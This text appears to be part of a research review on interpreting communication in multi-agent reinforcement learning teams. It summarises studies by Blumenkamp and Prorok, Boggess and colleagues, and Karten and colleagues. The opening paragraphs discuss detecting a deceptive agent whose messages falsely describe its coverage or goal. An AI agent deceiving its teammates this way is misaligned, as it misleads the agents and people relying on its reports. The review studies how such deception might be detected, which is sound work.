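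The communication graph can't reveal deception, because two agents in these experiments have a link whenever they are close enough, so an honest agent and a deceptive one in the same place have identical links. A learned graph wouldn't necessarily help either. The teammates learned to use messages in an honest team, so a heavy weight on a false message would show only that they relied on it. Even a perfect measure of influence would be the same for a true warning and a false one if both made the receiver brake. The GNN also passes messages along several links, so the last arrow before the receiver may come from an honest teammate that relayed false information.

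Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network, the interpreter, to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observations from its message. The reconstructions matched the observations well for the cooperative agents but not for the new one, whose messages gave a false picture of the area it had covered or of its goal. Although the new agent might just have used a different code, its teammates' networks hadn't changed, so they would still process its messages as if they came from a cooperative agent. Another interpreter, trained on the teammates' combined messages, showed that their estimates of the team's coverage also became wrong.

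We can read messages this way only if we know what the sender observed, which is easy in a simulator. If we compared a message with the readings that the junction's network received, we would also miss Murimi's reversed readings, because the message could describe those wrong readings accurately. We would need an independent measurement, such as a neighbouring junction's count of the cars it had sent towards the first. Murimi's results are slight evidence that content is worth checking, since on the small grid a baseline that checks the consistency of messages averaged 0.632 on three of the faults, compared with 0.612 for the detector in step 4.

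### Explaining a team without its communication graph

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the tasks agents complete and leave out their messages. They list each agent's completed tasks in order for an episode, then merge the lists into one diagram. Each node is a task labelled with the agents that completed it, and an arrow means that one task came before another.

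Suppose robot 1 clears an obstacle, robot 2 puts out a fire, and the two then rescue a victim together. The diagram has arrows from "obstacle" and "fire" to "victim", and the "victim" node lists both robots. No arrow connects "obstacle" and "fire", because neither robot's list shows which came first. An arrow means that a robot did one task before the other, not that the first task was necessary for the second.

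The method explains when agents do a task by comparing many episodes and looking for the shortest logical rule that separates the cases where they did it from the others. It uses "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for the rest. It answers "why not" questions by listing the missing conditions and "what" questions by listing the tasks that come next.

A diagram of one episode with nine agents and seven tasks has eight nodes. A baseline that draws a separate flowchart for each agent has 534 nodes, but it covers 100 episodes. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so covering them all takes 800 nodes. The answers can also become too vague to use. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 possible conditions and no definite ones.

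Boggess and colleagues tested the method by showing people tables and written rules made from the diagrams. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 with the baseline. They rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. In a second study, 21 people used the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict what robots would do. They did better than with the baseline on all three types of question, by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations, and rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities.

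The second study's questions probably favoured the new method. One asked participants to select every task that *could* come next, but the baseline lists only tasks that are certain to come next. The results show that people can understand and use the "may" conditions, but not that they can use them to find a fault. Both studies recruited through university mailing lists, and the participants' average ages were about 23 and 24, so they may not represent people who operate robots. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), had 116 participants answer questions about search-and-rescue robots, but it also tested summaries of behaviour, not communication graphs.

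### Has anyone tested people on a communication graph?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a learned communication graph helps people understand a team. The closest work is *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, in which Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) put people into teams with trained agents.

In their first experiment, a parent had to find a lost child on a grid, and the child could send one symbol. Some participants used symbols the agents had learned, in which similar symbols referred to nearby places, and others used symbols without this structure. After exclusions, 76 people remained. Teams took 12.74 steps on average with the structured symbols and 13.64 with the others. The difference came from trials in which the person played the child and sent the symbol. When the person played the parent and interpreted the agent's symbol, the structure made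 no significant difference.

In the second experiment, 126 people each drove one car in Traffic Junction. They saw warning triangles where the other cars' messages suggested a car might be. People avoided collisions in 74.6% of trials when the cars sent messages at every step, 80.1% when they sent about half as many, and 79.1% when they sent 30% as many. People seem to do slightly better with fewer messages, which is encouraging for sparse graphs. But the participants saw decoded locations, not a drawing of who was sending to whom.

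Experts' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. *MARLens* (2024) presents a visual tool for exploring how traffic-light agents behave, and all six experts who tried it said it was useful. But in the first study by Boggess and colleagues, people answered many more questions correctly with the new summaries than with the old ones, yet rated the two about the same, so ratings don't always reflect understanding. Karten and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people saw visual explanations of a game-playing agent and still couldn't predict its next action better than chance.

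A test of communication graphs could use Traffic Junction too. Participants would watch a recording, then either predict whether a car will brake or identify the car with a broken sensor. One group would see only the recording, a second would also see the real graph, and a third would see a graph from a different episode. If the second and third groups did equally well, the real graph might be making people more confident without helping them answer correctly.
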